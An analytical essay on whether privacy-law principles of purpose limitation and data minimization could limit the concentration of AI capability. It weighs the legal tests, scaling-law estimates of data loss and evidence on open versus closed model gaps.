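# Can Data Minimization Law Limit the Concentration of AI Capability?

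## What are purpose limitation and data minimization, and why might they affect who can build powerful AI?

Purpose limitation and data minimization are two rules of privacy law. Purpose limitation bars an organisation that collected personal data for one stated purpose from using it for an incompatible one. Data minimization allows an organisation to process only the personal data that its stated purpose requires. Both rules are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since 2018, and some US states have their own versions.

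Legislators wrote these rules to protect individuals. More recently, some advocates, most prominently at the AI Now Institute, a US policy research organisation, have proposed also using them to keep a handful of companies from turning their users' data into a lasting lead in AI. Training a powerful model takes a great deal of data and computing power, and the largest technology firms have both. A law that kept their users' emails, posts and searches out of training would deprive them of data that most of their rivals never had. The proposal would work only if several assumptions were all true.

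### What the rules require

Article 4 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A person can be identifiable indirectly, such as through a location trail or an online identifier. A patient's entry in a doctor's files is personal data, and so is a forum post under a pseudonym if someone could work out who wrote it, even if the post is public.

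The same article defines the controller as the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. The controller is legally responsible for that processing, which covers nearly anything done with the data, from collecting it to erasing it. A doctor's practice that decides to keep a patient list, and what to put on it, is a controller, and so is an AI company that decides to train a model on its users' posts.

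Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires controllers to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and forbids further processing that is incompatible with those purposes. *Principle (b): Purpose limitation*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, on a UK law derived from the GDPR, gives the example of a family doctor who gives the patient list to a spouse who runs a travel agency, so that the agency can offer holiday deals to patients who need to recuperate. The patients gave their details to get treatment, and using those details to sell them holidays is incompatible with that purpose.

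Most cases are less clear. A new purpose can be lawful if it is compatible with the original one, and Article 5 treats scientific research and statistics as compatible, subject to safeguards. Under the British guidance, organisations should assess other purposes by considering the link between the old and new purposes, what people would reasonably expect, how sensitive the data are, what could happen to the people concerned and which safeguards are in place. These factors don't settle whether training a chatbot on ten years of photo captions is compatible with the original purpose of showing those captions to the user's friends.

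Article 5(1)(c) sets out data minimization, which requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. The ICO gives the example of a recruitment agency that sends every applicant the same questionnaire, including health questions that matter only for certain manual jobs. Asking applicants for office jobs those questions is excessive. The same guidance forbids collecting personal data "on the off-chance that it might be useful in the future", which is roughly how a company might stockpile text for models it has yet to design.

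What counts as necessary depends on the purpose, though, and the controller states the purpose. A company that says it needs data to deliver parcels can justify collecting very little, but if it says it needs data to build a general-purpose AI model, a great deal can seem necessary. Data minimization therefore restricts a company less when its stated purpose is broad, and it relies largely on purpose limitation to keep that purpose narrow.

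Article 3 also limits the law geographically. It covers controllers established in the EU, and controllers elsewhere if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. The law therefore applies to a US company's handling of its European users' data, but mostly not to its handling of American users' data.

### From the OECD guidelines to the GDPR

Both rules are older than the web. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, adopted the first internationally agreed privacy principles in 1980 and kept the basic ones when it revised the text (OECD, 2013). They call for limits on data collection and require organisations to specify their purposes by the time they collect the data. Organisations must keep later uses to those purposes or compatible ones, unless the person consents or the law authorises the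 new use.

The OECD text was a recommendation, but the Council of Europe's *Convention for the Protection of Individuals with regard to Automatic Processing* (1981), usually called Convention 108, put similar principles into a treaty that required data to be "adequate, relevant and not excessive". The EU kept "not excessive" in its 1995 directive and replaced it with "limited to what is necessary" in the GDPR. The significance of that change is disputed. CIPL (2025), a think tank at the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, calls it linguistic rather than substantive and maintains that the GDPR permits very large datasets where the purpose needs them. "Necessary" sounds stricter than "not excessive", but it is still tied to a purpose, so CIPL's conclusion about large datasets doesn't depend on whether the new wording changed the substance. In the US, some states have adopted a test close to the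 European one, and Maryland has a stricter test tied to the product the consumer requested.

None of these texts lists limiting market power among its aims, so any limit they place on concentration would be a side effect. The stated aims of the GDPR, in Article 1, are to protect people's rights and the free movement of personal data inside the EU. The OECD similarly paired privacy with the free flow of data, out of concern that restrictions at borders would damage economies. Article 5 of the GDPR has no size threshold, so the same principles apply to a village dentist and a company with a billion users.

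### Where personal data enter a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers make a large model. They first collect and clean an immense number of examples from across the internet. In pre-training, the model learns from billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it produces a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, developers shape the model's behaviour and skills by training it further on chosen examples, and by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. The reward sometimes comes from human preferences and sometimes, in mathematics or coding, from an automatic check. Every stage needs compute, the computing power that trains and runs models. The experts estimate that acquiring the resources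 to build a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars.

Personal data can enter AI training data by three routes. The first is scraping, in which developers automatically copy public web pages such as biographies, comments, staff directories and forum arguments. The second is first-party content, the posts, emails, photos and searches of people who use a company's own services. The third is chats with the model itself, a newer kind of first-party data that developers of AI products get whether or not they also own a social network. In *Safeguarding Data and Innovation*, Kak and Myers West told a US House subcommittee in October 2023 that Italy's privacy regulator had temporarily banned ChatGPT that year, and that the ban ended after OpenAI made changes that included letting users keep their conversations out of training.

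It is hard to find out how much data comes in by each route. The EU's AI Act now requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. In *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, Maynard compared the summaries for eleven models from seven providers. All the providers declared publicly available datasets. OpenAI and Meta also declared user data, while the providers of the Swiss model Apertus, the Polish model Bielik and Hugging Face's SmolLM3 declared none. OpenAI's summary distinguishes data from products such as ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex, which it lists, from logs of interactions with its models, but it is not obvious how the two differ. Providers have to report only whether they used a type of source, not how much of it, and nobody audits their answers.

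More summaries have appeared since, but the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), published in August, reported that no provider had listed the specific websites it crawls. Outsiders can therefore establish that some leading models are trained on user data, but not how much of the training data it makes up.

### The case for privacy law as a curb on concentration

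Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who lead AI Now, have twice urged Congress to pass a federal privacy law with strong minimization rules, in House testimony in October 2023 and before a Senate committee in July 2024. In the Senate testimony, *The Need to Protect Americans' Privacy and the AI Accelerant*, they predicted that such rules would act as "a powerful curb on the concentration of power" in the sector.

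Kak and Myers West argue that large-scale AI needs data and compute, and that the same few firms have an advantage in both. Google, Microsoft and Amazon dominate access to compute, and they collect good data about billions of people through products that are nearly impossible to avoid. High-quality data are scarce, they argue, so a few firms can hold an advantage even though data in general are abundant. By high-quality data they mean datasets with a lot of human curation and feedback, specialised data from fields such as finance and health care, and data with assurances of accuracy and diversity. A smaller model trained on such data can outperform a larger one trained on worse data, so a data advantage can substitute for some compute as well as add to a compute advantage.

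They also expect the advantage to grow. Reddit, Stack Overflow and X have restricted free access to their content, and large AI firms have signed expensive deals with publishers. As the open web becomes more restricted or less valuable, companies that own the platforms where people write, film and search will have a supply of data that others can't buy. More users also generate more data, which the company can use to improve the product and attract more users.

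Minimization law would interrupt this at two points. Limits on collection would shrink a large firm's stock of first-party data. Purpose limitation would restrict what the firm could do with the data it still held, and would stop it from "endlessly combining data collected for distinct purposes" to widen its lead. An email provider could still process email to deliver it, but would need more than a change in its terms of service before training a model on the archive. Kak and Myers West cite as a precedent a case in which the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, penalised Amazon for keeping children's voice recordings and rejected the excuse that they would improve the algorithm behind its Alexa assistant.

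They emphasize that minimization rules apply whether or not the user consents, since few people can bargain with a company they cannot avoid. This is right about necessity, because consent does not make superfluous data necessary. It is less accurate about purpose, because the OECD guidelines allowed new uses of data with consent, and the British guidance still does. A firm with a billion daily users is well placed to ask for that consent.

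The evidence for this argument is weaker than its logic. Much of the testimonies' evidence on first-party data concerns what firms could do. OpenAI had reportedly trained on YouTube data, so Google might use YouTube, Gmail and Drive; Microsoft "can potentially use" data from its enterprise services. This reasoning was fair in 2023 and 2024, when companies disclosed even less than they do now, but it shows that firms had an opportunity without showing how much they gained from it.

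In a 2023 analysis, the AI Now Institute called the GDPR's broad principles "woefully underenforced" and blamed vague standards of necessity and overburdened regulators. It preferred bright-line rules that prohibit particular kinds of data or use outright. (It also uses "data minimization" as an umbrella term that includes purpose limitation and limits on storage time, which the GDPR lists as separate principles.) It said such prohibitions would be good for competition, giving a ban on behavioural advertising as its example. A House witness or a regulator could accept that claim and still doubt that it extends to AI training.

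### Five conditions

For these rules to curb concentration, five things have to hold.

1. The lead rests on data. If chips, money and skilled staff explain most of the distance between the leading firms and everyone else, taking away data leaves that distance about where it was. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, which could make users' data more valuable or less, depending on what the post-training consists of.
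2. The data are personal. Privacy law has little grip on computer code, on mathematics problems that a program can mark, or on synthetic data, which algorithms generate to mimic the real thing.
3. The rules forbid the use. CIPL argues that pre-training justifies a more flexible reading of necessity, and the GDPR has a ground called legitimate interest that can allow processing without anyone's consent.
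4. Regulators enforce the rules, against the largest companies and soon enough to matter. A fine that arrives years after the model has shipped leaves the model in place.
5. The rules weigh more on large firms than on their rivals. A start-up that scrapes the web is processing personal data too, about people who have never heard of it and whom it has no easy way to ask.

The case holds only if all five conditions do, so it can be unlikely even if each condition is plausible. If each had an 80% chance and they were independent, all five would hold about a third of the time. They probably aren't independent, but that doesn't necessarily make it more likely that all five hold. For instance, tougher enforcement makes companies more likely to obey the prohibition, but it also raises the cost of compliance, which may burden a company with two lawyers more than one with several hundred.

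## How much of the leading firms' advantage comes from personal data?

The first two of the five conditions, that the leading firms' advantage rests on data and that those data are personal, are more factual than legal. Evidence up to December 2026 suggests that personal data explain a fairly small part of these firms' lead in model capability. The evidence is best for text, because researchers have measured how much worse models perform when trained on smaller datasets. It is worst for chat logs, because only the companies that hold them can measure their value.

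### Six kinds of training data

*Layered Data, Layered Power* (Radsch, 2026) sorts the data behind generative AI by who controls them: a firm's own data, data it licenses, material from the public web, and synthetic data. Radsch works at the Open Markets Institute, a US anti-monopoly group. The table below separates chat logs from a firm's other data and adds the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model attempts problems and learns from its scores.

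| Input | Who holds it | Is it personal? | What is known of its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scraped web text | Anyone who crawls the web | In part | The main source of pre-training text |
| Licensed data | Publishers and platforms, which usually sell to several buyers | In part | Known only from reported prices |
| First-party content | Google, Meta, Microsoft, X | Mostly | Huge in volume, hardly measured in public |
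| Chat and agent logs | Companies with popular AI products | Mostly | Hardly measured in public |
| Synthetic data | Anyone with a good model and enough compute | Where it describes real people | Now standard in pre-training |
| Practice tasks | AI developers and their suppliers | Rarely | Part of post-training, the source of a growing share of gains |

Scraped text is the hardest of these to monopolise. Public datasets such as FineWeb and DCLM already cover most of the web that a crawler can reach, according to *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), and a start-up can download them. But fresh crawling is getting harder. Radsch reports that Cloudflare, which routes about 20% of global web traffic, now blocks AI crawlers by default. Site owners are more reluctant to block Google's AI crawling because they fear losing their place in search results. That gives Google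 an edge in scraped text, but the edge comes from its position in search, which a minimization rule would not change.

Licensed data are available to any firm that can pay. Reddit made $60 million deals with both Google and OpenAI for a continuous supply of its users' posts. Radsch finds exclusive licences "extraordinarily rare" and concludes that licensed data are unlikely to decide who dominates as long as exclusive licences remain rare.

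Advocates of minimization worry most about first-party content. Google has more than 500 million users on each of 15 products, and people upload more than 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute. According to Radsch, Google trains models on YouTube while telling other companies that doing so breaks its terms. Meta has used public Facebook and Instagram posts, Microsoft has drawn on LinkedIn and GitHub, and X has passed user data to xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. Much of this is personal data, since a face, a voice or a username can identify someone, though code on GitHub mostly isn't about anyone. Public posts are only partly exclusive, because outsiders can copy them wherever the platform fails to stop them. Mail and private messages are the most exclusive content and the most plainly personal, so a minimization rule would restrict their use the most.

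Many recent gains in AI capability come from post-training, in which developers use practice tasks that a program can grade automatically. Privacy law mostly doesn't cover these tasks, so minimization rules would leave part of the leading firms' advantage intact. Agent logs are a small exception. When a user asks a coding agent to fix a real bug, the company could turn its log of the job into a practice task, and that log is personal data because it records someone's work.

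### What a smaller dataset costs

Researchers describe the trade-off between data and compute with scaling laws, equations that predict how good a model will be from its size and the amount of text it learns from. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the best-known one:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token of text it has not seen. A token is a piece of a word, equal to about 0.8 words in English. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and text. Researchers estimate the other constants from experiments.

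Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and concluded that developers were then training models that were too large on too little text. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, which was four times as large and trained with the same amount of compute.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 data points from one of the original figures, refitted the equation and reported two errors in the published constants. The original paper had rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which was enough to make its predictions inaccurate, and an error in the fitting procedure had stopped the calculation too early. The original team confirmed the second error. The corrected constants are A = 482.0 (originally 406.4), B = 2085.4 (originally 410.7), a = 0.348 (originally 0.34) and b = 0.366 (originally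 0.28).

If a privacy rule cut the training text of a 400-billion-parameter model from 15 trillion tokens to 10 trillion, the data term B/D^b would rise from 0.084 to 0.094 with the printed constants, adding 0.010 to the loss. To offset this with a larger model, the developer would have to lower the parameter term A/N^a by the same amount, from 0.046 to 0.036, which takes about 827 billion parameters. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so a model with 2.07 times the parameters and two thirds of the tokens would need about 1.4 times the original compute.

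| Constants | Rise in loss | Parameters needed to undo it | Training compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, as printed | 0.010 | 2.07 times | 1.38 times |
| Original, before rounding | 0.009 | 1.85 times | 1.23 times |
| Corrected | 0.005 | 1.41 times | 0.94 times |

With the corrected constants, the damage is half as large. A rise of 0.005 in the loss means that the probability the model gives to the right next token falls by about half a percent on average. The developer can undo this with a model of 566 billion parameters and slightly less training compute than before. Training takes less compute because the original model had 37.5 tokens per parameter, well above the ratio of about 20 that minimizes training compute for a given loss under the corrected law, while the new model has about 18.

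The larger model costs about 41% more to run for every answer, because the compute needed rises roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. For this reason, developers have been using more text to improve smaller models instead. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from a research group that tracks AI trends, reports that recent open-weight models learned from about 20 times more data per parameter than the ratio given by the 2022 scaling law. A company that uses more parameters to make up for having less text loses some of the saving from smaller models on every query. Google can absorb the extra cost more easily than a start-up that rents its chips, so a rule that took the same share of text from everyone would tend to favour the firms with the most compute.

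Compute can replace only some of the data. Under the corrected law, even an infinitely large model, whose parameter term is zero, can't match the original model if the text falls below about 1.4 trillion tokens, a cut of roughly 90%. All of these figures extrapolate far beyond the models used to fit the law, the largest of which had about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens.

A developer short of text can more simply train on the same text more than once. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites 2023 experiments in which up to four passes over the same text worked almost as well as training on new text, after which the gains fell quickly. Based on that finding, one and a half passes over 10 trillion tokens would do nearly as well as one pass over 15 trillion, with no increase in parameters or compute.

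The scaling law may be inaccurate when text is repeated many times, though. It implies that a shortage of text hurts small and large models equally. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters that repeated a small dataset many times, and found that the shortage hurt the larger models more. If the same holds at full scale, adding parameters makes up for missing text less well than the worked example implies.

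The bigger weakness of a token count is that it treats all text as equal. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment in which a model did best after researchers removed half of an already cleaned web dataset. A privacy rule would also remove text selectively, taking out forum posts, personal pages and conversations while leaving code and reference works nearly intact. A model might then lose very little skill in mathematics but a good deal of knowledge about how people talk about being ill, and the average loss would hide this difference.

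### The stock of public text, and ways around it

Villalobos and colleagues, who have updated their 2022 paper, also estimated how much public text there is. Common Crawl, the free archive behind most open datasets, holds about 130 trillion tokens. The pages that search engines index hold about 510 trillion, with a plausible range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. After discarding poor text and allowing for training on the rest several times, they put the effective stock at around 400 trillion. Training datasets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year, and at that pace the largest training runs would use up the stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median estimate of 2028.

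Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social platforms and messaging apps each hold on the order of a quadrillion tokens of private text, and that adding all of it would delay the data shortage by only about a year and a half. The actual delay would probably be shorter. Rival companies hold the text, so no single training run is likely to get all of it, and social media posts are probably worse training material than web pages. The paper also calls training on such data "a grave violation of the privacy of the users".

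The coming shortage of training text strengthens Kak and Myers West's argument that companies with their own platforms gain as text on the open web runs out. The same archive of posts could be worth more in 2029 than in 2024. How much more depends on whether developers learn to train models with less text.

Researchers have made some progress in getting more out of limited data. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) note that web text grows about 3% a year while the compute used for pre-training grows fourfold. They restricted models to 200 million tokens and looked for the best result they could get with unlimited compute. They greatly strengthened weight decay, a penalty on large parameter values that discourages a model from memorising its training text. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. The combination matched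 what the standard method would achieve with 5.17 times as much data. Running several models at once takes a lot of compute, but a single model an eighth of the group's size, trained to imitate the group, kept 83% of the benefit of averaging.

Xu and colleagues got a further improvement, equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much text, by also training the model on copies of the text with random tokens hidden. All these experiments are tiny compared with a commercial training run. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), which covers models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, presents its figures for larger models as illustrations and warns that the best method can require too many consecutive training steps to be practical under a deadline. The methods also need more compute in exchange for using less data, so they help most where chips are plentiful.

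Synthetic data involve a similar trade-off. Developers usually make them by having a model rewrite real documents in other words or formats. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) describes such rewrites as a standard ingredient of pre-training, and reports that the best share of rewrites in the training mix grows with the scale of training. In one experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on rewrites of a fixed collection of 5 billion tokens outperformed the model that had written them. However, Villalobos and colleagues note that models trained repeatedly on model output can drift towards uniform and unrealistic text, although mixing in human writing helps.

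Radsch doubts that synthetic data will help newcomers catch up, because generating good synthetic data takes a good model, and good models have so far needed a lot of real data. This objection is weaker than it was, because newcomers can now generate synthetic data with an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the parameters for anyone to download. They don't need to have collected the data it was trained on.

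Synthetic data can give developers more to train on, but they don't necessarily exempt developers from data protection law. The GDPR still applies to a paraphrased biography because it relates to an identifiable person, though it doesn't apply to an invented arithmetic problem.

### From users back to models

Chat logs grow every time people use the product. After the model answers a question, the user may rate the answer, rephrase the question, accept the suggested code or give up, and each reaction is some evidence of how good the answer was. The company can use that evidence to train the next model, and a better model can attract more users, who add more chat logs.

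Radsch thinks dominance is more likely when this loop combines two kinds of learning. The first is learning across users, where one person's correction improves everyone's answers. The second is learning within a user, where the product adapts to one person's habits, so that person would have to start again with a rival.

The leading companies have plenty of people to learn from. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September 2026. In October, PPC Land reported that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier. (A monthly count includes people who open the app once, so the two figures are further apart than they look.)

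Companies have also changed their terms to let them train on what these people write. Radsch describes large technology firms that made permission to train a condition of using their products, especially the free versions. Most did so without explicitly notifying users, and those that offered a choice typically left training on by default. Anthropic, which had kept consumer chats out of training by default, announced in August 2025 that it would train on them unless users opted out.

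None of this shows how much the loop improves a model. Many people ask for help with similar emails, so the hundredth million users should add much less than the first million. But reactions from people doing difficult work, such as a programmer who rejects a subtle error, are hard to get any other way. A company might learn more from a few demanding customers than from a great many casual ones, in which case user counts are a poor guide to which companies benefit.

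The same overlap between people explains why individual refusals have so little effect. If one person wrote a million tokens of a 15-trillion-token dataset, removing those tokens would raise the loss by less than a billionth under the corrected scaling law. Removing a random tenth of the text would raise it by about 0.001. Other people with similar jobs, worries and turns of phrase have already supplied nearly the same information, so the model can still make reasonably accurate guesses about the person who withdrew. Economists call this a data externality, meaning that what one person shares also reveals something about others, including people who chose not to share.

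A company that loses almost nothing when a user refuses has little reason to pay or bargain for that user's data. Opt-outs therefore do little to limit concentration unless a very large share of users, or a distinctive group, opts out. If most speakers of a small language withdrew, for example, there would be little data from similar people to replace theirs. This is a point in favour of Kak and Myers West's preference for rules that apply regardless of consent, because a rule that removes a whole category of data also removes the data that could replace any one user's.

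### Is data a barrier to entry?

Abbott and Marar, in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, an article from the free-market Mercatus Center, argue that data do not keep newcomers out of generative AI. Google had far more user data than OpenAI, but OpenAI's ChatGPT became the most popular chatbot. By November 2024, 17 labs had produced models better than the original GPT-4. Newcomers can scrape, license or buy the data they need, and having the right data matters more than having the most. For example, a facial recognition system for a large American city will work better if it is trained on 100,000 varied faces than on a million faces of one gender or race.

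Abbott and Marar's dispute with Radsch is partly over what "barrier" means. Abbott and Marar count an entry cost as a barrier only if it delays or hinders entry in a way that leaves consumers worse off than some government remedy would. By that standard, a firm could have a large and lasting data advantage without there being a barrier. Radsch asks who controls the flow of data and how that control carries over from one market into the next. They disagree less about the facts than their conclusions suggest. Radsch accepts that exclusive licences are rare, and Abbott and Marar accept that feedback from more users may improve a model.

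Some of the evidence for the Mercatus position is weak. Abbott and Marar list Grok among models that learned entirely from public web data, but according to the source they cite, Grok also learned from Elon Musk's X platform, which belongs to the same group as Grok's developer. Their examples of successful entrants include OpenAI and Anthropic, which received billions of dollars and large amounts of computing power from Microsoft and Amazon. These two companies show that a start-up can become a leading AI developer without much user data of its own if another company supplies the computing power.

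Several of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot, which makes Kimi, and Z.ai, which makes GLM. Neither company owns a search engine or social network on the scale of Google's or Meta's. If the personal data those services collect were essential, Moonshot and Z.ai should be far behind.

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026, on an index that combines many tests of capability. On December 3, 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's open-weight model Ergo 177 days behind, although Amazon has far more customers to draw data from than Moonshot.

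Some comparisons show a wider gap, so the headline figure may understate the lag in some skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured the lag in cybersecurity skills in October 2026. A LessWrong post, *how far behind are open models*, compares when closed and open models crossed the same thresholds, and one comparison shows a gap of around 10 months.

Compute could account for much of the leading firms' advantage. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took 5.8 trillion trillion operations to train. Epoch's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is more than ten times higher. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on the index and GPT-5 scored 150, well within the margin of error, but GPT-5 came out more than five months earlier.

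Among the closed models, Meta's Muse Spark and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 155 and 156 on the same index in April 2026, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released that February, scored 157. The margins of error overlap, so the order means little. But Meta and Google have decades of posts, searches and videos between them, while Anthropic has no social network or search engine. If first-party content greatly improved general-purpose models, Meta and Google would probably have a clear lead over Anthropic.

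User data could be valuable even though the gap is small, because developers can train a model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. If open-weight developers do this with ChatGPT or Claude, they benefit indirectly from whatever those models learned from users. User data might then help a company reach a capability first without keeping it ahead for long. Outsiders can't easily tell how often open-weight developers use distillation. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with its full data recipe.

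Use of AI is much more concentrated than capability. In figures that Abbott and Marar cite for December 2025, ChatGPT had 61% of the chatbot market, and Microsoft's Copilot, built on OpenAI's models, had another 13%. Many laboratories had comparable models at the time. User data may contribute to this concentration by making people reluctant to leave a product that knows their habits. Rules that made switching easier could spread customers among more companies while the same few companies still controlled the frontier models.

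## May data collected for another purpose, or for research, be reused to train AI?

Purpose limitation is the rule most likely to keep a large platform's archive of private posts, photos and messages out of AI training, because users supplied many of them years before the platform planned to train a chatbot. To train on the archive under the GDPR, the platform needs the users' consent, a law that authorises the new use, or a good argument that training is compatible with the original purpose. Scientific research and statistics automatically count as compatible, which gives AI companies a reason to describe their work as research.

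### Ten-year-old posts and the compatibility test

Article 6(4) of the GDPR sets out the compatibility test. Its five factors are much the same as those in the British guidance: the link between the original and new purposes, the context in which the data was collected, the nature of the data, the possible consequences for the people it concerns, and the safeguards in place. The list is open-ended and assigns no weights to the factors.

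The test applies only when the purpose has changed. Funta and Kohlenz (2026), in *Purpose Limitation and Machine Learning under the GDPR*, give the example of a shop that collects customers' addresses to deliver goods and later uses them to train a recommendation system. They also treat training, validation and use of a model as legally distinct stages, each of which may change the purpose again.

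Suppose a social network wants to train a general-purpose language model on posts its European users wrote in 2016. Its privacy notice at the time mentioned showing posts to the audience the user chose, personalising the feed, selling advertising and "improving our services".

The link between the purposes is weak. The company's best argument is the phrase about improving services, which might cover a filter that removes spam from the feed. That argument is much less convincing for a model the company sells to law firms and programmers who have never used the network.

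The context also counts against the company, at least for private posts. Recital 50 of the GDPR refers to what people can reasonably expect based on their relationship with the controller, and few people posting holiday photos in 2016 expected the company to train a chatbot on them. Someone who posted publicly, unlike someone writing to forty friends, at least accepted that strangers would read the post. In a 2013 opinion, the EU's national regulators also considered the balance of power between user and company, which favors the company when all of a user's friends are on its network.

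As for the nature of the data, ten years of posts will contain diagnoses, prayers, political arguments and details of people's sex lives. The GDPR protects all of these as special category data. Some users were children when they posted. The company can filter out obvious cases but is unlikely to catch every illness mentioned in passing.

The consequences for users are the hardest factor to judge. Most users would notice no effect, but a model can memorise a passage and reproduce it for a stranger, and removing something from a trained model is much harder than deleting a post.

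Of these factors, the company has the most control over the safeguards. It could leave out private posts and everything written by minors, remove names and contact details, test the model for memorised text, notify every user and honour every objection. These measures could partly make up for weaknesses on the other factors, but they would not create a link between the purposes.

On balance, messages and friends-only posts should fail the test. Public posts by adults who were given clear notice and an easy way to object could pass or fail. If the posts fail, the company would need consent or an authorising law under the wording of Article 6(4), and a legitimate interest in training would not be enough by itself.

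But the company carries out this assessment itself. For this reason, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, call the criteria "somewhat insubstantial and arbitrary" and consider the principle rather toothless in practice. Funta and Kohlenz read the same legal provision as a "constrained flexibility mechanism rather than a deregulatory gateway". Their reading is fair, but a constraint that a company applies to itself in private works only if a regulator is likely to check.

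Even a strict regulator would find the test poorly suited to limiting concentration, because none of the five factors concerns competitors. The test may also stop the network from training on its archive, but it does little to restrict training on new posts. If the network rewrites its privacy notice today to include AI training, using posts from tomorrow onwards involves no change of purpose, although the company still needs a legal ground for using them.

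The test does help the advocates' case in one respect, because it constrains the company that owns the archive more than a start-up that scrapes public posts. The start-up collects the posts for the stated purpose of training, so it needs a legal ground but has no earlier purpose of its own to respect.

### Is "developing AI" a specific purpose?

Rewriting the privacy notice works only if AI training is specific enough to count as a purpose. Funta and Kohlenz doubt that "machine learning" is. It is a method, and the GDPR requires a purpose that lets people foresee what will happen to their data and how far the processing will go. Customers can foresee little of this if a company tells them only that it will use their data for machine learning.

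Regulators have been more accommodating. In its guidance, the CNIL, France's data protection regulator, accepts the development of a general-purpose model as a purpose if the developer names the type of model and the functions that are technically feasible. It considers "developing a generative AI" too vague, but accepts developing a large language model that can answer questions, write text and code, translate, summarise and classify. The CNIL also encourages developers to state the riskiest foreseeable capabilities, the functions they have ruled out and the terms on which they will release the model.

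The UK's ICO took a similar position in its 2024 consultation on generative AI. It warned that developers who define their purpose as broadly as developing a generative AI model will struggle to explain which processing that purpose covers. It also treated building a base model and building an application on top of it as separate purposes, so a developer can't justify building the model simply by pointing to the application.

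The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, acknowledged in Opinion 28/2024 that the Article 6(4) test may be relevant to developing AI models. It did not analyse the test and left national regulators to assess how it applies, so there is no common European answer for the ten-year-old posts.

The CNIL's approach is workable, but it doesn't restrict developers much. The makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini could all satisfy it with nearly the same statement of purpose. Accepting a long list of functions as one purpose also makes a very large dataset easier to justify.

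### Does a company laboratory do scientific research?

Under Article 5(1)(b), a controller doing scientific research or statistics does not have to apply the five factors. Article 89 instead requires the controller to minimise the data, for instance by replacing names with codes, and to use data that identify nobody if that is enough for the research. EU or national law may also allow exceptions to some individual rights, including the rights to see one's data and to object. The controller still needs a legal ground for the processing and a separate justification for any special category data.

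As worded, Article 89 applies according to the purpose of the processing, although Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier describe it as exempting research institutions. It can therefore cover processing by a company and exclude processing by a university. Under Recital 159, research should be interpreted broadly to include technological development, applied research and privately funded research.

In 2020, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, proposed reading "research" more narrowly, as work that follows recognised methods and ethical standards and aims to increase society's knowledge and wellbeing rather than mainly serve private interests. A company team that measures how often models repeat personal details and publishes its methods would probably qualify, but one that trains the next commercial chatbot on the same posts and publishes only its benchmark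 scores probably wouldn't.

Many large training runs fall between these examples. A company can publish a paper about a model and start charging for access to it a month later. The GDPR has no rule for dividing a training run into scientific and commercial parts, so the outcome depends largely on whose description of the project a regulator accepts.

The exception for statistics seems a poor fit for chatbots, even though training turns text into numerical parameters. Recital 162 requires the result to be aggregate data and bars using it for decisions about particular people. The EDPB concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous. A chatbot that can describe a named person may not meet the first condition, and one that helps a recruiter rank applicants may not meet the second.

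### Research exceptions in Britain and Asia

The UK has gone further than the EU in writing commercial research into law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 covers any research that can reasonably be described as scientific, whether or not it is commercial and whoever funds it. The House of Lords voted to add a public interest requirement, but the Commons removed it. South Korea and Singapore also give companies considerable room to reuse data.

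| Law | Can commercial research qualify? | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR | Yes, but how far is disputed | Article 89 safeguards |
| UK: Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Yes, explicitly | No likely substantial damage or distress, and generally no decisions about particular people |
| South Korea: Personal Information Protection Act | Yes, including privately funded technology development | The company must pseudonymise the data and may not re-identify anyone |
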